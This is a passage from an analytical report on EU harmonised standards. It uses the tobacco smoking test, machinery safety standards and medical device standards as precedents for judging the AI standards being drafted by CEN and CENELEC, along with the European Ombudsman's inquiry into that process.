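Unlike the machine, smokers cover some of the holes with their lips and fingers, and they take bigger or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they are used to. In 2018 the Dutch public health institute RIVM retested 100 cigarette brands using a more intense Canadian method, in which the machine takes 55 millilitres every 30 seconds with all the holes blocked. The results were at least about twice as high as with the ISO method, and for some brands more than twenty times as high. Nearly all the brands exceeded the legal limits.

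That comparison is somewhat unfair to the manufacturers, because legislators set the limits with the ISO method in mind and few smokers block every hole. But the ratio between the two methods varied widely from brand to brand, so smokers could not even use the official figures to tell which cigarettes delivered less tar.

The ISO method passes two of this reference's three tests. It passes the agreement test because two laboratories that follow it will get similar results, and the failure test because a cigarette with a strong blend and no ventilation can exceed 10 milligrams of tar. It fails the third because the manufacturer can bring that cigarette under the limit by adding holes that the smoker then covers, so a passing result is little evidence about harm. EU law requires the laboratories that verify the results to be independent of the tobacco industry, but their independence doesn't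 fix this flaw in the method.

Industry influence helped produce and preserve this bad test, but capture may not fully explain it, because public authorities accepted the test too. Stella Bialous and Derek Yach studied the industry's internal documents for *Whose standard is it, anyway?* (2001) and concluded that tobacco companies had largely determined ISO's tobacco standards, mainly through their joint research association, CORESTA. This evidence is unusually direct because lawsuits in the United States had forced the companies to release the documents. However, the American Federal Trade Commission had adopted nearly the same puffing routine in the 1960s, and European legislators wrote the ISO methods into the 2014 directive long after researchers had described the problem with the holes.

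Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a Dutch foundation for preventing youth smoking, asked the national product safety authority to take cigarettes off the market if they exceeded the limits when people smoked them normally. The authority refused, and a court in Rotterdam referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice. In February 2022 the Court ruled in case C-160/20 that the directive did require the ISO methods, and that the industry's part in writing them did not by itself make the directive invalid. It also held that the methods could not bind the public in general, because the EU had never published them in its Official Journal, but that they could bind manufacturers, who had access to them through the national standards bodies. The Court left the Rotterdam court to decide what this meant for the foundation's claim.

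Tobacco is an extreme example, because its makers had strong reasons to hide how harmful their product was. A toaster manufacturer has no such reason, since it gains nothing when its product burns someone. Makers of AI systems probably fall somewhere in between. Failures can lose them customers, but some failures harm people who aren't customers, such as rejected job applicants. The cigarette test also shows why measurement conditions matter in an AI standard. A committee can weaken a limit without changing the number by choosing the conditions under which the provider measures.

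### What engineers know and what they don't

The European Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people with deep technical skill and industry experience, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's proposal to apply the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Under such a rule, nobody who works for an AI provider could sit on the committee.

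This is convincing for much of a standard. Someone who has run an image classifier in a hospital knows how it fails when the hospital buys a new scanner, and a committee without such people would write tests that miss common faults or nobody can carry out. The Commission's answer is weaker on conflicts of interest, because a duty to disclose clients would not exclude anyone.

The argument from expertise also has a limit. Suppose that software for sorting job applications wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 14% of qualified women. An engineer can measure the gap, explain what causes it and estimate how much closing it would reduce the software's accuracy. But whether a gap of four percentage points is acceptable is a legal and political question, and experience in building the software does not help answer it.

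Choosing a maximum temperature for a toaster involves a value judgement too, but everyone wants fewer burns, and doctors can say at what temperature skin burns. With fundamental rights, people disagree about what counts as harm, and a choice that protects one group can harm another. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, made a similar point in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry in September 2025. She wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the appropriate level of safety and protection of rights, in addition to technical ones.

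In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) doubts that standards bodies have the expertise or the legitimacy to make such decisions. More experts from civil society would help with expertise. Equinet's people know discrimination law, and their presence makes it harder for a working group to treat a question about rights as an engineering question. They should also take part in the technical work, because the choice of a data set or an error measure can determine who is harmed by a system's mistakes.

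Democratic legitimacy is harder to provide. ANEC and Equinet are unelected too, and a compromise between Google and a trade union is still a private agreement. If a standard must decide how much unequal treatment is tolerable, someone accountable to voters should at least knowingly approve that choice.

### What the Court of Justice requires

CEN and CENELEC answer first to their members, the national standards bodies. Their duties to the public come from EU law, and the Court of Justice has extended those duties in two judgments.

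The first case concerned a youth centre in Dublin that James Elliott Construction had built on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. A mineral in the stone swelled, cracking the floors and ceilings. The builder sued, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such stone. In October 2016 the Court held in case C-613/14 that it could interpret a cited harmonised standard because the standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's control of the process, including its "detailed monitoring" of the drafting. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not oblige the Irish court to treat the stone as fit for sale under the contract.

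The second point could matter to someone harmed by an AI system, because a judge in a contract dispute may find a system defective even if it meets the standard. But James Elliott is about interpretation, and it doesn't establish that a person can ask a court to strike out a clause for being too weak.

If harmonised standards are law, people should be able to read them. CEN and CENELEC sell them through the national bodies. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards on toys and nickel, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission in case C-588/21 P, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. Later that year ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the EU's General Court over access to European standards that reproduce ISO and IEC texts. That dispute matters for AI because JTC 21 is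 taking its logging standard from a joint project that ISO leads.

Free access helps people check a standard after it has been cited, when only a formal objection can change its legal effect. It doesn't show them who asked for a clause or what the committee rejected. On access to this information, the Commission takes a narrow view of the 2024 judgment. It argues that drafts, minutes and agendas aren't part of EU law because they have no legal effect. It also says it must refuse to release them because doing so would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require the release of such documents.

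### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold them. By its own account, JTC 21 uploads the minutes to its online platform, and several Commission officials can log in there. So the Commission's answer depends on a distinction between holding a document and being able to open it. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask the Commission to review that answer.

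In July, the group had complained to the European Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private, so the complaint had to be about the Commission's supervision of them.

Anjinho opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025 with thirteen questions. One was about the Commission's statement to Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC wrote or how they wrote it. She found this statement hard to reconcile with recent case law.

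The Commission changed its position in its reply of February 2026, recognising a "central role" for itself before, during and after the drafting, and a responsibility for detailed monitoring. It pointed out that the standardisation request obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have involved small firms and civil society. But it still described the organisations' structure and rules as their internal matter, and refused to release drafts and minutes itself. It said that the effect on the standards bodies' business model would have to be assessed if a rule were to make them publish their groups' membership and documents.

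In her April letter, Anjinho wrote that the reply and the documents she had inspected clarified how the Commission monitors the work and tries to make it inclusive. She was not yet satisfied about transparency and asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more.

In her decision of 25 November 2026, she found no maladministration. According to the official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She also stressed that transparency matters in any procedure that produces measures so important for EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several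 suggestions.

Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced her request for more transparency under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Corporate Europe Observatory can fairly claim that she shared part of its concern, but she made no finding against the Commission, and her suggestions are not binding.

The finding of no maladministration is also narrow. Anjinho examined whether the Commission had supervised the process properly, not whether the drafts would protect anyone. No AI standard had been cited when the Commission replied to her, so the substantive review she credited had so far consisted of the Commission's comments on drafts.

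For now, someone who wants to know who argued for a clause can register with their national standards body, ask to take part in the European work and read the minutes on the platform, as the Commission described in January 2025. They would then have to follow the committee's confidentiality rules.

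## How well have harmonised standards worked for machinery?

About 800 harmonised standards support the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive, according to the minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (European Commission, 2026). Roughly half of them are also ISO or IEC standards. The Directive's requirements are nearly as general as the AI Act's. For example, a driver must be able to see well enough to operate the machine without endangering anyone. Standards committees have spent decades turning such requirements into specific distances, failure rates and forces. In several cases, people died before anyone corrected the standard.

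### Three layers of standards

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard on where to place safety devices, sorts machinery standards into three types.

| Type | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Principles for all machinery | ISO 12100, on assessing and reducing risk |
| B | One aspect of safety, or one kind of safety device | ISO 13855, on the distance between a safety device and the danger |
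| C | One kind of machine | EN 474-1, on earth-moving machinery |

ISO 12100 consists mostly of process requirements. The designer describes how people will use the machine, lists its hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and decides which risks to reduce. Two assessors could easily rate the same risk differently. But ISO 12100 also fixes the order of protective measures. The designer first tries to remove the hazard, then guards against whatever remains, and only then warns the user. A manufacturer that puts a warning sticker next to an exposed blade where a guard would fit has not followed the standard, and most assessors would agree that it hasn't.

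ISO 12100 on its own does not give a manufacturer the full presumption of conformity, because it leaves the detailed requirements for particular machines to type C standards. If a type C standard differs from a type B standard, the type C standard takes precedence for machines built to it, so the committee that knows the machine decides the numbers. In September 2026 the European Commission cited a large batch of standards in its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), and all but four concern particular kinds of machine, such as snow throwers, tyre-curing machines and slaughterhouse traps for cattle. JTC 21 is mostly writing horizontal standards for AI, which are closer to ISO 12100 than to type C standards.

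### How far away a light curtain must stand

A light curtain is a row of light beams in front of a machine. When a hand breaks a beam, the machine stops. But a press takes a moment to stop, and if the curtain is too close, the hand gets there first. ISO 13855 therefore sets a minimum distance, which the 2010 edition calculated as follows:

S = K × T + C

S is the distance in millimetres, K is the speed of the approaching hand or body, and T is the time from when the beam is broken to when the danger ends. C allows for how far a hand can reach through the curtain before the curtain detects it. If the thinnest object the curtain reliably detects is d millimetres thick, and d is at most 40, then C is 8 × (d − 14).

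Take a press that needs 0.2 seconds to stop, with a curtain that detects objects 30 mm thick:

1. The allowance C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm.
2. For a hand, K is 2,000 mm per second, so S = 2,000 × 0.2 + 128 = 528 mm.
3. Since this is more than 500 mm, the designer may use walking speed, 1,600 mm per second, instead. That gives 1,600 × 0.2 + 128 = 448 mm.
4. A designer who uses the lower speed may not go below 500 mm, so the curtain must stand at least 500 mm from the danger.

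The current edition, from 2024, keeps both speeds and the 500 mm rule but replaces C with two terms. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety equipment, gives the new formula as S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z. D<sub>DS</sub> is the largest of the allowances for the ways a person could reach past the curtain. Z is an extra margin for things like measurement error and brakes that weaken. If the reach allowance for the press is still 128 mm, Z can be as high as 52 mm without taking S above 500 mm. A designer who measures T has to use the longest of ten measurements.

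The change to the reach allowance closed a gap. According to an interview in the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, people could easily get a hand or arm under a curtain's protective field, and designers now have to calculate this reach as well.

This requirement passes all three tests. Two assessors with a tape measure and a stopping-time meter will get the same result, and a press with its curtain at 400 mm fails. The requirement is also directly linked to preventing harm, because a hand that moves no faster than the assumed speed can't reach the tool before the tool stops. The standard excludes people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, and children under 14. ISO calls its approach speeds "time tested and proven in practical experience", which is weaker support than accident records would be.

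ISO published the new edition in November 2024, and the Commission cited it 22 months later. All citations under the Machinery Directive end on 20 January 2027, when a new law replaces the directive. This citation will therefore have legal effect for less than five months unless the Commission repeats it under the new law.

### Dangerous failures per hour

A well-placed light curtain is useless if the relay behind it sticks and the press keeps moving. ISO 13849-1 deals with this by grading the safety-related parts of a control system into five performance levels, each with a limit on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The right-hand column below shows each limit converted for a machine that runs 4,000 hours a year.

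| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | At the limit, one failure about every |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 years |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 25 years |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 83 years |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 250 years |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 2,500 years |

No one can run a press for 250 years to check this figure, so the designer calculates it from the failure rates of the components, whether a second channel can stop the machine if one fails, how many faults the system detects, and whether a single cause such as overheating could disable both channels. Even at level d, a fleet of 10,000 such machines could have 40 dangerous failures a year. Most would injure no one, because a failure can only hurt someone who is in the way at the time.

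Two engineers given the same component data should get similar results. They may disagree about which level the machine needs, because that depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. A type C standard can settle this by specifying a level. For example, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set level d as the default for the safety functions of industrial robots.

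The failure rate covers hardware that wears out or breaks at random. A programming error is present from the first day and produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise. ISO 13849-1 therefore has no failure rate for software and relies on process requirements for specifying, reviewing and testing it. The problem is worse for a camera system that has learned to recognise people, which may overlook a kneeling worker every time even when all its components work. A designer could calculate level e for its electronics without learning how often the system misses someone.

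### How hard a robot may press

Most industrial robots work behind fences, but collaborative robots share a workspace with people and may bump into them or trap a hand against a table. In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that limits the force and pressure of such contact at 29 places on the body. The limits are higher for a bump than for clamping, because a bumped body part can move away. They are meant to keep contact around the point where it starts to hurt, which should be well below the point of injury.

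To find that point, researchers at the University of Mainz and the German accident insurers' research institute pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults with steadily increasing force until it hurt. The insurers' association, DGUV, paid for the study, and its summary, *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, reports large differences between people. On the pad of the non-dominant index finger, the median threshold was 58 newtons, about the weight of 6 kg. A tenth of the volunteers felt pain there at 35 newtons or less, and another tenth only at 102 or more. On the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons. The researchers counted 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements.

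This was a real improvement. The older limits came from published literature and unsystematic laboratory tests, according to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*. But the study has several weaknesses as a basis for a safety limit:

- The volunteers were healthy, and DGUV warns that the results don't readily transfer to sick people.
- Forty of the 100 were metalworkers, who had higher thresholds than the others. Men also had higher thresholds than women. A robot that meets the limits may therefore hurt a kitchen worker more than the averages suggest.
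- The probe clamped the body slowly. The limits for impacts came from literature surveys, according to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a later clinical trial. DGUV (2019) reports on volunteer studies that tested both clamping and impact and produced a proposed set of limits for each.

The standards writers also had to choose whose pain threshold to base the limits on. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) explains that they used specific pressure values chosen from the spread of results. On that same index finger, half the volunteers felt pain at a peak pressure of 185 newtons per square centimetre or less, but ISO/TS 15066 permits 270, so more than half would have felt pain at the limit. That may be acceptable for rare contact at work, but it is a value judgement. The low number of bruises doesn't show that the limit is acceptable,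 because the volunteers signalled when the pressure began to hurt. The study therefore gives little evidence about what 270 does to someone whose pain starts at 84.

The limits also depend on what the robot is holding. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked at a 2016 conference whether a weak robot handling a knife would be acceptable. The designer has to answer that question in the risk assessment, where assessors are more likely to disagree.

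Even so, this is a meaningful limit on how a machine behaves around people. An assessor can press the robot against a measuring device and check whether it exceeds the limit. The limit applies to the robot's contact with the body, whether a simple program or a neural network chose the movement. Few properties of an AI system that ranks job applicants can be measured in a comparable way.

ISO/TS 15066 gave no presumption of conformity because it was only a technical specification. ISO incorporated it into ISO 10218-2 in 2025, and the Commission cited that standard in September 2026, ten years after the limits first appeared.

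### The driver's view from an excavator

EN 474-1, the general standard for earth-moving machinery, relied on ISO 5006 to specify what the driver must be able to see. ISO 5006 contains both a test method and performance criteria, so in principle it could be a model for AI standards.

After fatal accidents in Germany, a German citizen twice petitioned the European Parliament, blaming poor visibility from the driver's seat of machines built to the standard. The Commission notified a formal objection on 27 March 2014, according to CECE (2017), the association of European construction equipment makers. About nine months later, the Commission concluded in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27* (2015) that machines built to the standard did not let drivers see enough to avoid endangering themselves or others. The decision removed the presumption of conformity from the visibility clause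 but kept it for the rest of the standard.

CECE (2016), representing the manufacturers, argued that losing the presumption of conformity did not make the machines dangerous or illegal, and that no market surveillance authority in Europe had acted against an earth-moving machine over visibility. The legal point is correct, but the lack of enforcement is weaker evidence, because until 2015 an authority would have had to overcome the standard's presumption of conformity. After that, the authorities had no agreed criteria for adequate visibility. KAN's *Standardization of earthmoving machinery* describes how they had to develop their own and settled on five.

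The case does show that the standard's weak limits had shaped the design of excavators. In *Earth Moving Machinery*, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, acknowledged that ISO 5006 had driven the design of many models on sale and that manufacturers might not manage a sudden change. Where they could not redesign a machine quickly, HSE expected them to revise the instructions.

Repairing it took much longer than restricting it:

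- **2018:** CEN improved the standard, but the new version still left visibility problems on hydraulic excavators. In 2019 the Commission cited it with a narrower restriction for these machines.
- **2021:** The Commission examined the next version and concluded that it could lift the visibility restriction, as recorded in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1813* (2021). It then restricted the standard for a different defect.
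- **2022:** The Commission wrote that its 2021 text had confused two separate shortcomings. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/621* (2022) kept the visibility restriction for excavators after all.

Eight years after the objection, an excavator maker still couldn't rely on the standard for visibility. The Commission had reached two different decisions on the same text within six months. Meanwhile, ISO had revised ISO 5006 at the authorities' request.

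The second defect concerned quick couplers, which let a driver change buckets and other tools without much manual work. A tool that does not lock properly can fall off. Member states had recorded many deaths and serious injuries, and the standard did not require a system that actively warned the driver.

CEN issued a new edition of EN 474-1 in 2022 and later began work on an amendment to fix remaining safety problems. In October 2025, CECE (2025) complained that the outside consultants' assessment had kept the working group from making progress on the amendment. The stricter checks meant to keep vague or inadequate clauses out of the Official Journal can also delay fixes to clauses already there. CEN's draft amendment, *EN 474-1:2022/prA1*, would also exclude autonomous mobile machinery from the standard.

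Assessors could probably agree on whether a machine met ISO 5006, since the standard specified what to measure and what result to require. But its criteria allowed machines whose drivers could not see people they might run over.

### Wood chippers and ride-on mowers

A wood chipper can pull a person towards its blades if their sleeve catches on a branch. In July 2012 France objected to the chipper standard, EN 13525, because two of its clauses did not properly consider that a trapped operator might be unable to reach the emergency stop. The European Commission agreed that machines built to the standard posed major risks and noted that people had already died. *Commission Implementing Decision 2014/934/EU* (2014) withdrew the reference to the whole standard, 29 months after the objection. CEN published the next edition in 2020.

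Until the Commission decided, the standard's older citation made it easier to defend chippers with this defect. Full withdrawal then removed the presumption of conformity for every other hazard too, including those France had not questioned. The restriction on excavators was more precise but harder to draft correctly.

Newer cases have not moved much faster. Germany objected to a standard for household garden shredders in May 2023, and by March 2026 the Commission had restricted it and was correcting the wording. France has also objected to the standard for ride-on lawnmowers, EN ISO 5395-3, citing data on accidents in which the mowers overturned. At a meeting of the Commission's expert group in April 2026, member states pointed to safety gaps and supported stricter stability requirements, though some wanted more talks. The Commission put the matter on the next meeting's agenda.

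A handful of objections among 800 standards could mean that nearly all are sound, or that few people look for defects until someone is hurt. In the excavator, chipper and mower cases, the evidence came from accidents. When a machine crushes someone, there is usually an investigation, and the investigator can see which machine did it. If a program wrongly rejects someone's job application, that person may never know a program was involved. A defective AI standard could therefore remain in force much longer without anyone objecting.

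### What accident figures can show

If the standards work, machines that follow them should injure fewer people, but the available statistics are not good enough to check this properly. The research firm CSIL, which is studying accidents with high-risk machinery for the Commission, told the expert group that national data are inconsistent, lack detail and are reported using different methods. The study mainly covers accidents at work, because the structure of the European Injury Database made its records on other accidents unusable. This is a serious gap for mowers and garden shredders, which many people use at home.

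Even good accident counts often omit the cause. Both industry and member states asked the researchers to establish whether the machine was at fault. A worker who loses a finger in a press may have been using a machine with a badly placed light curtain, or one with a well-placed curtain that a colleague had switched off. In 2006 the federation of German industrial accident insurers estimated that people had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines. A distance formula can't prevent bypassing, but a designer can give workers less reason to do it.

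In its 2018 evaluation of the Machinery Directive, the Commission judged the law broadly effective, but it relied heavily on the opinions of manufacturers, authorities and other interested parties. These groups are better placed to judge whether the rules are clear and workable than to estimate how many injuries the rules prevented.

Fatal accidents at work have become rarer in the EU over recent decades, but it is hard to tell how much machinery standards contributed. Over the same period, many jobs moved from factories to offices, some dangerous production moved to other continents, and employers faced stricter duties to train workers and maintain equipment. Emergency medicine also improved, so some people now survive accidents that would once have killed them. General workplace figures include falls from roofs and traffic accidents, which a machinery standard does not affect. And since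 a standard applies to new machines, while a press can stay in use for thirty years, any benefit should appear slowly.

Evidence of harm needs the same caution. *Earth-moving machinery*, by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, cites a count by the French safety institute INRS of at least 200 crushing injuries over ten years, more than half of them fatal. The count shows that the danger is real, but without the number of machines or the hours they ran, we can't tell from it whether the danger grew or shrank, or how many of the victims a better standard would have saved.

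A convincing study would compare injuries per hour of use for machines of the same kind, in the same industry, built before and after a change in the standard. Excavators would be a good candidate, since the visibility requirements changed at a known time. Until someone does this, the case that machinery standards reduce harm rests mainly on how particular requirements work. This reasoning is strong for the light curtain and fairly good for the robot limits, but it does not support the old ISO 5006.

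### Machines that keep learning

Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It adds requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the law's term for behaviour that develops through techniques such as machine learning:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour develops in the intended way after sale.
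- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

An assessor could check the limit on movement with a tape measure, once the manufacturer has defined the space. The requirement on correction is much vaguer. It might mean an emergency stop, a software update or a way to undo what the machine has learned, and an assessor who expects one of these measures may reject a machine that offers another. The Regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving", so manufacturers can dispute whether the term covers a system that stops learning before it goes on sale. Experts are drafting a guide to the Regulation that will deal with AI, but it won't be binding.

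A notified body must always assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions, even if the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard. For some other risky machines, following such a standard can allow the manufacturer to self-assess. So far, notified bodies have very little to assess the machine-learning systems against. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards under the new Regulation in January 2025, but in August 2026 EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported that none dealing with AI was available yet.

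For the transition, CEN, CENELEC and the Commission's consultants are comparing about 670 existing standards with the new Regulation. The Commission plans to cite them again, with restrictions where they don't cover new requirements, such as those on AI. This is sensible because a manufacturer can still rely on an old standard for guards and brakes without gaining a presumption of conformity for software that the committee never considered. The September 2026 batch includes a four-part series on autonomous farm machinery, with parts on avoiding obstacles and on verification. These standards don't necessarily address learning, because a tractor can drive itself without changing its behaviour after sale.

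The expert group agreed that even the draft revision of ISO 12100 needed better alignment with the new Regulation. According to a French paper that the group discussed in April, the draft would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical, whereas the Regulation requires physical guards. Some participants thought that guards should not be the only permitted solution.

Under the EU's July 2026 amendment, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation in place of those in the AI Act. These must reflect the Act's rules on the system's properties, including robustness and human oversight, and its duties on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

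EUROGIP expects the change to spare manufacturers a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act, but notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, machine builders can use the AI Act's standards, but only once the Commission has cited them. If it hasn't cited a suitable standard by 20 January 2027, there will be a gap in how notified bodies assess a learned system that stops a machine when someone comes near. They will be able to use cited standards to check the stopping distance and the reliability of the electronics, but will have to find their own method for testing how often the system fails to detect a person.

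## How well have they worked for medical devices?

Makers of medical devices follow some standards that set measurable limits, much like those for presses and robots. They also follow standards for how a company manages risks, writes software and studies its users. Most of the AI Act's requirements also govern how a company works, so medical devices are a closer precedent for AI than machinery is.

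### Limits on current and rules for companies

IEC 60601-1 covers the basic safety of electrical medical equipment. One requirement limits leakage current, the small current that escapes from the mains circuit and can pass through a patient. The tester runs the equipment at slightly more than its highest rated voltage, connects it to a circuit that stands in for the human body, and measures the current. For most parts that touch a patient, the limit for alternating current is 100 microamps in normal use and 500 with a single fault, such as a broken earth wire. For parts that may touch the heart, the limits are 10 and 50 microamps, because a much smaller current can disturb the heartbeat if it enters the heart directly.

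This requirement passes all three tests. Two laboratories will get similar readings, badly insulated equipment fails, and less current through the heart means less danger.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, contains nothing comparable. It sorts software by the harm it could contribute to: class A if no injury is possible, B if only non-serious injury is possible, and C if death or serious injury is possible. The higher the class, the more work the manufacturer must do and document. For example, a class C program needs a detailed design for each unit. An assessor can check whether the manufacturer ran the tests it planned, and a company with no test records will fail. But the standard sets no limit on how many faults may remain and no minimum for how often the program must be right.

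IEC 62366-1 takes the same approach to usability. The manufacturer works out how a nurse or patient could use the device wrongly and cause harm, improves the design, and then watches representative users try the finished version. If three nurses out of fifteen set the wrong dose, the manufacturer must find out why and consider whether to change the design. The standard doesn't set a number of errors at which the device fails the test.

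Even IEC 60601-1 refers manufacturers to their own risk management in many places. In the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014), assessors and industry asked the standard's writers to do this sparingly and to concentrate on specific safety solutions. If an assessor has to look in the manufacturer's risk file to find out what counts as a pass, manufacturers are no longer held to a common limit.

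### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The risk file follows ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices. As under ISO 12100 for machinery, the manufacturer lists the hazards and estimates the risks. It then reduces any risks that exceed criteria it wrote in advance. ISO 14971 "does not specify acceptable risk", so the manufacturer decides what is acceptable.

Two manufacturers can both follow ISO 14971 and treat the same defect differently. Suppose the door latch of an infusion pump breaks once in 100,000 uses and lets the drug flow freely. A manufacturer whose criteria accept that rate can leave the latch alone, while a competitor that accepts only one failure in a million has to redesign it.

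The EU's medical device directives demanded more, requiring manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and didn't mention a threshold below which they could stop. In October 2010, ISO's members confirmed the standard by a broad majority. A month later the Commission, which could itself object to standards at that time, formally objected to several harmonised standards, including this one.

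The European committee responded by changing the annexes that link the standard to the law. Team-NB (2015), an association of notified bodies, pointed out that the requirements were identical in the 2007 international text and the 2009 and 2012 European editions. But the new annexes, in CEN's *Medical devices* (2012), stated that following the standard was not enough to conform fully to any of the law's essential requirements. They listed seven "content deviations" where the standard differed, or might seem to differ, from the law.

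The table compares these with the 2014 paper, in which notified bodies and industry tried to work out what manufacturers should do about them.

| Question | ISO 14971:2007 | EU law, according to the 2012 annexes | Advice in the 2014 paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May the manufacturer disregard negligible risks? | Yes | No, it must reduce and weigh them all | Record every hazard, its risk and the measures taken |
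| May it set a threshold for acceptable risk? | Yes | Not before it has reduced and weighed all risks | Yes, preferably based on harmonised standards |
| May cost limit safety measures? | Yes, within reason | No | Cost is relevant, but the manufacturer may not trade safety for business interests |
| When must it weigh risk against medical benefit? | When a risk exceeds its criteria | For each risk, and for all risks together | For each unacceptable risk, and always for all risks together |
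| May it stop once a measure makes the risk acceptable? | Yes | No, unless further measures would not improve safety | Yes |
| What must it make safe first? | The design | The design and construction | The design and construction |
| Do warnings reduce risk? | Yes | No | Instructions for safe use do, but statements of remaining risk don't |

Under the annexes, the first pump maker would have to fit a stronger latch if one existed, no matter how much it cost or how rarely the old one broke. The maker also could not count a warning label as reducing the risk.

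Manufacturers had two good objections. First, almost any device can be made slightly safer, so a literal reading gives them no point at which to stop, and patients may be unable to afford the result. Second, the annexes' flat exclusion of cost is hard to reconcile with the main directive's preamble, which said that readers should interpret "reducing" risk in the light of "technical and economical considerations" compatible with a high level of protection.

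But the alternative in the 2014 paper returns much of the decision to the manufacturer. It treats a risk as acceptable if death or serious harm is "unlikely", but sets no threshold for that word. Of the 18 people in the working group, 12 came from manufacturers or their associations, and the paper's first page notes that the Commission had not accepted it. The paper may still have made assessors more consistent, partly by giving them a shared list of questions and partly by making the requirement easier to meet.

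Its most useful suggestion was that manufacturers take their stopping point from harmonised standards for particular devices. A maker of heart monitors doesn't have to invent an acceptable leakage current, because IEC 60601-1 sets a limit. A process standard can therefore rely on product standards for limits, where those standards exist.

Lawmakers and standards bodies both helped settle the disagreement. Regulation 2017/745, which replaced the main directive, clarifies that reducing risk "as far as possible" means doing so without harming the balance of benefit and risk. ISO revised its standard in 2019 and removed the annex that had caused much of the disagreement, according to *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, a set of answers from BSI, the British standards body. The European edition at first had no annex linking it to the law. A 2021 amendment added annexes for the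 two current regulations without changing the technical content, according to BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*. The Commission has since cited the amended standard.

The dispute lasted more than a decade and ended with clearer law and better annexes, but manufacturers still write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Act contains both positions from that dispute. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". The writers of a standard for AI risk management have to specify who makes that judgement and on what basis, and they have few product standards to draw on.

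### A hip replacement that passed the wear test

In a conventional artificial hip, a metal ball turns in a plastic cup, which gradually wears away. In the 1990s manufacturers returned to an older design in which the cup was also metal, hoping it would last longer in young and active patients.

The international wear test for hips, ISO 14242-1, uses a machine that presses the ball into the cup and rocks it as if the patient were walking. According to *Improved Wear Performance of Highly Cross‐Linked Versus Conventional Polyethylene*, which used a recent edition of the test on plastic liners, the load varies between 300 and 3,000 newtons and the machine makes up to 5 million movements at one per second. The full run takes about 58 days and represents two and a half to five years of walking. The test assumes that the cup sits at its intended angle and that the ball stays centred in it.

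Surgeons can't always place a cup that precisely, and loose tissue around the joint can let the ball shift. The ball then rubs on the cup's rim, which is called edge loading. *Simulation and measurement of wear in metal-on-metal bearings in vitro* (Fisher, Al Hajjar and colleagues, 2012) and *Effect of femoral head size on the wear of metal on metal* (Al-Hajjar, Fisher and colleagues, 2012) report tests of metal hips under these conditions at the University of Leeds. The researchers tilted the cup steeply in some tests, and in others moved the centres of the ball and cup half a millimetre apart during each step. The table shows the wear in cubic millimetres per million cycles.

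| Condition | 28 mm ball | 36 mm ball | 39 mm resurfacing hip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard test | 0.99 | 0.35 | Less than 0.2 |
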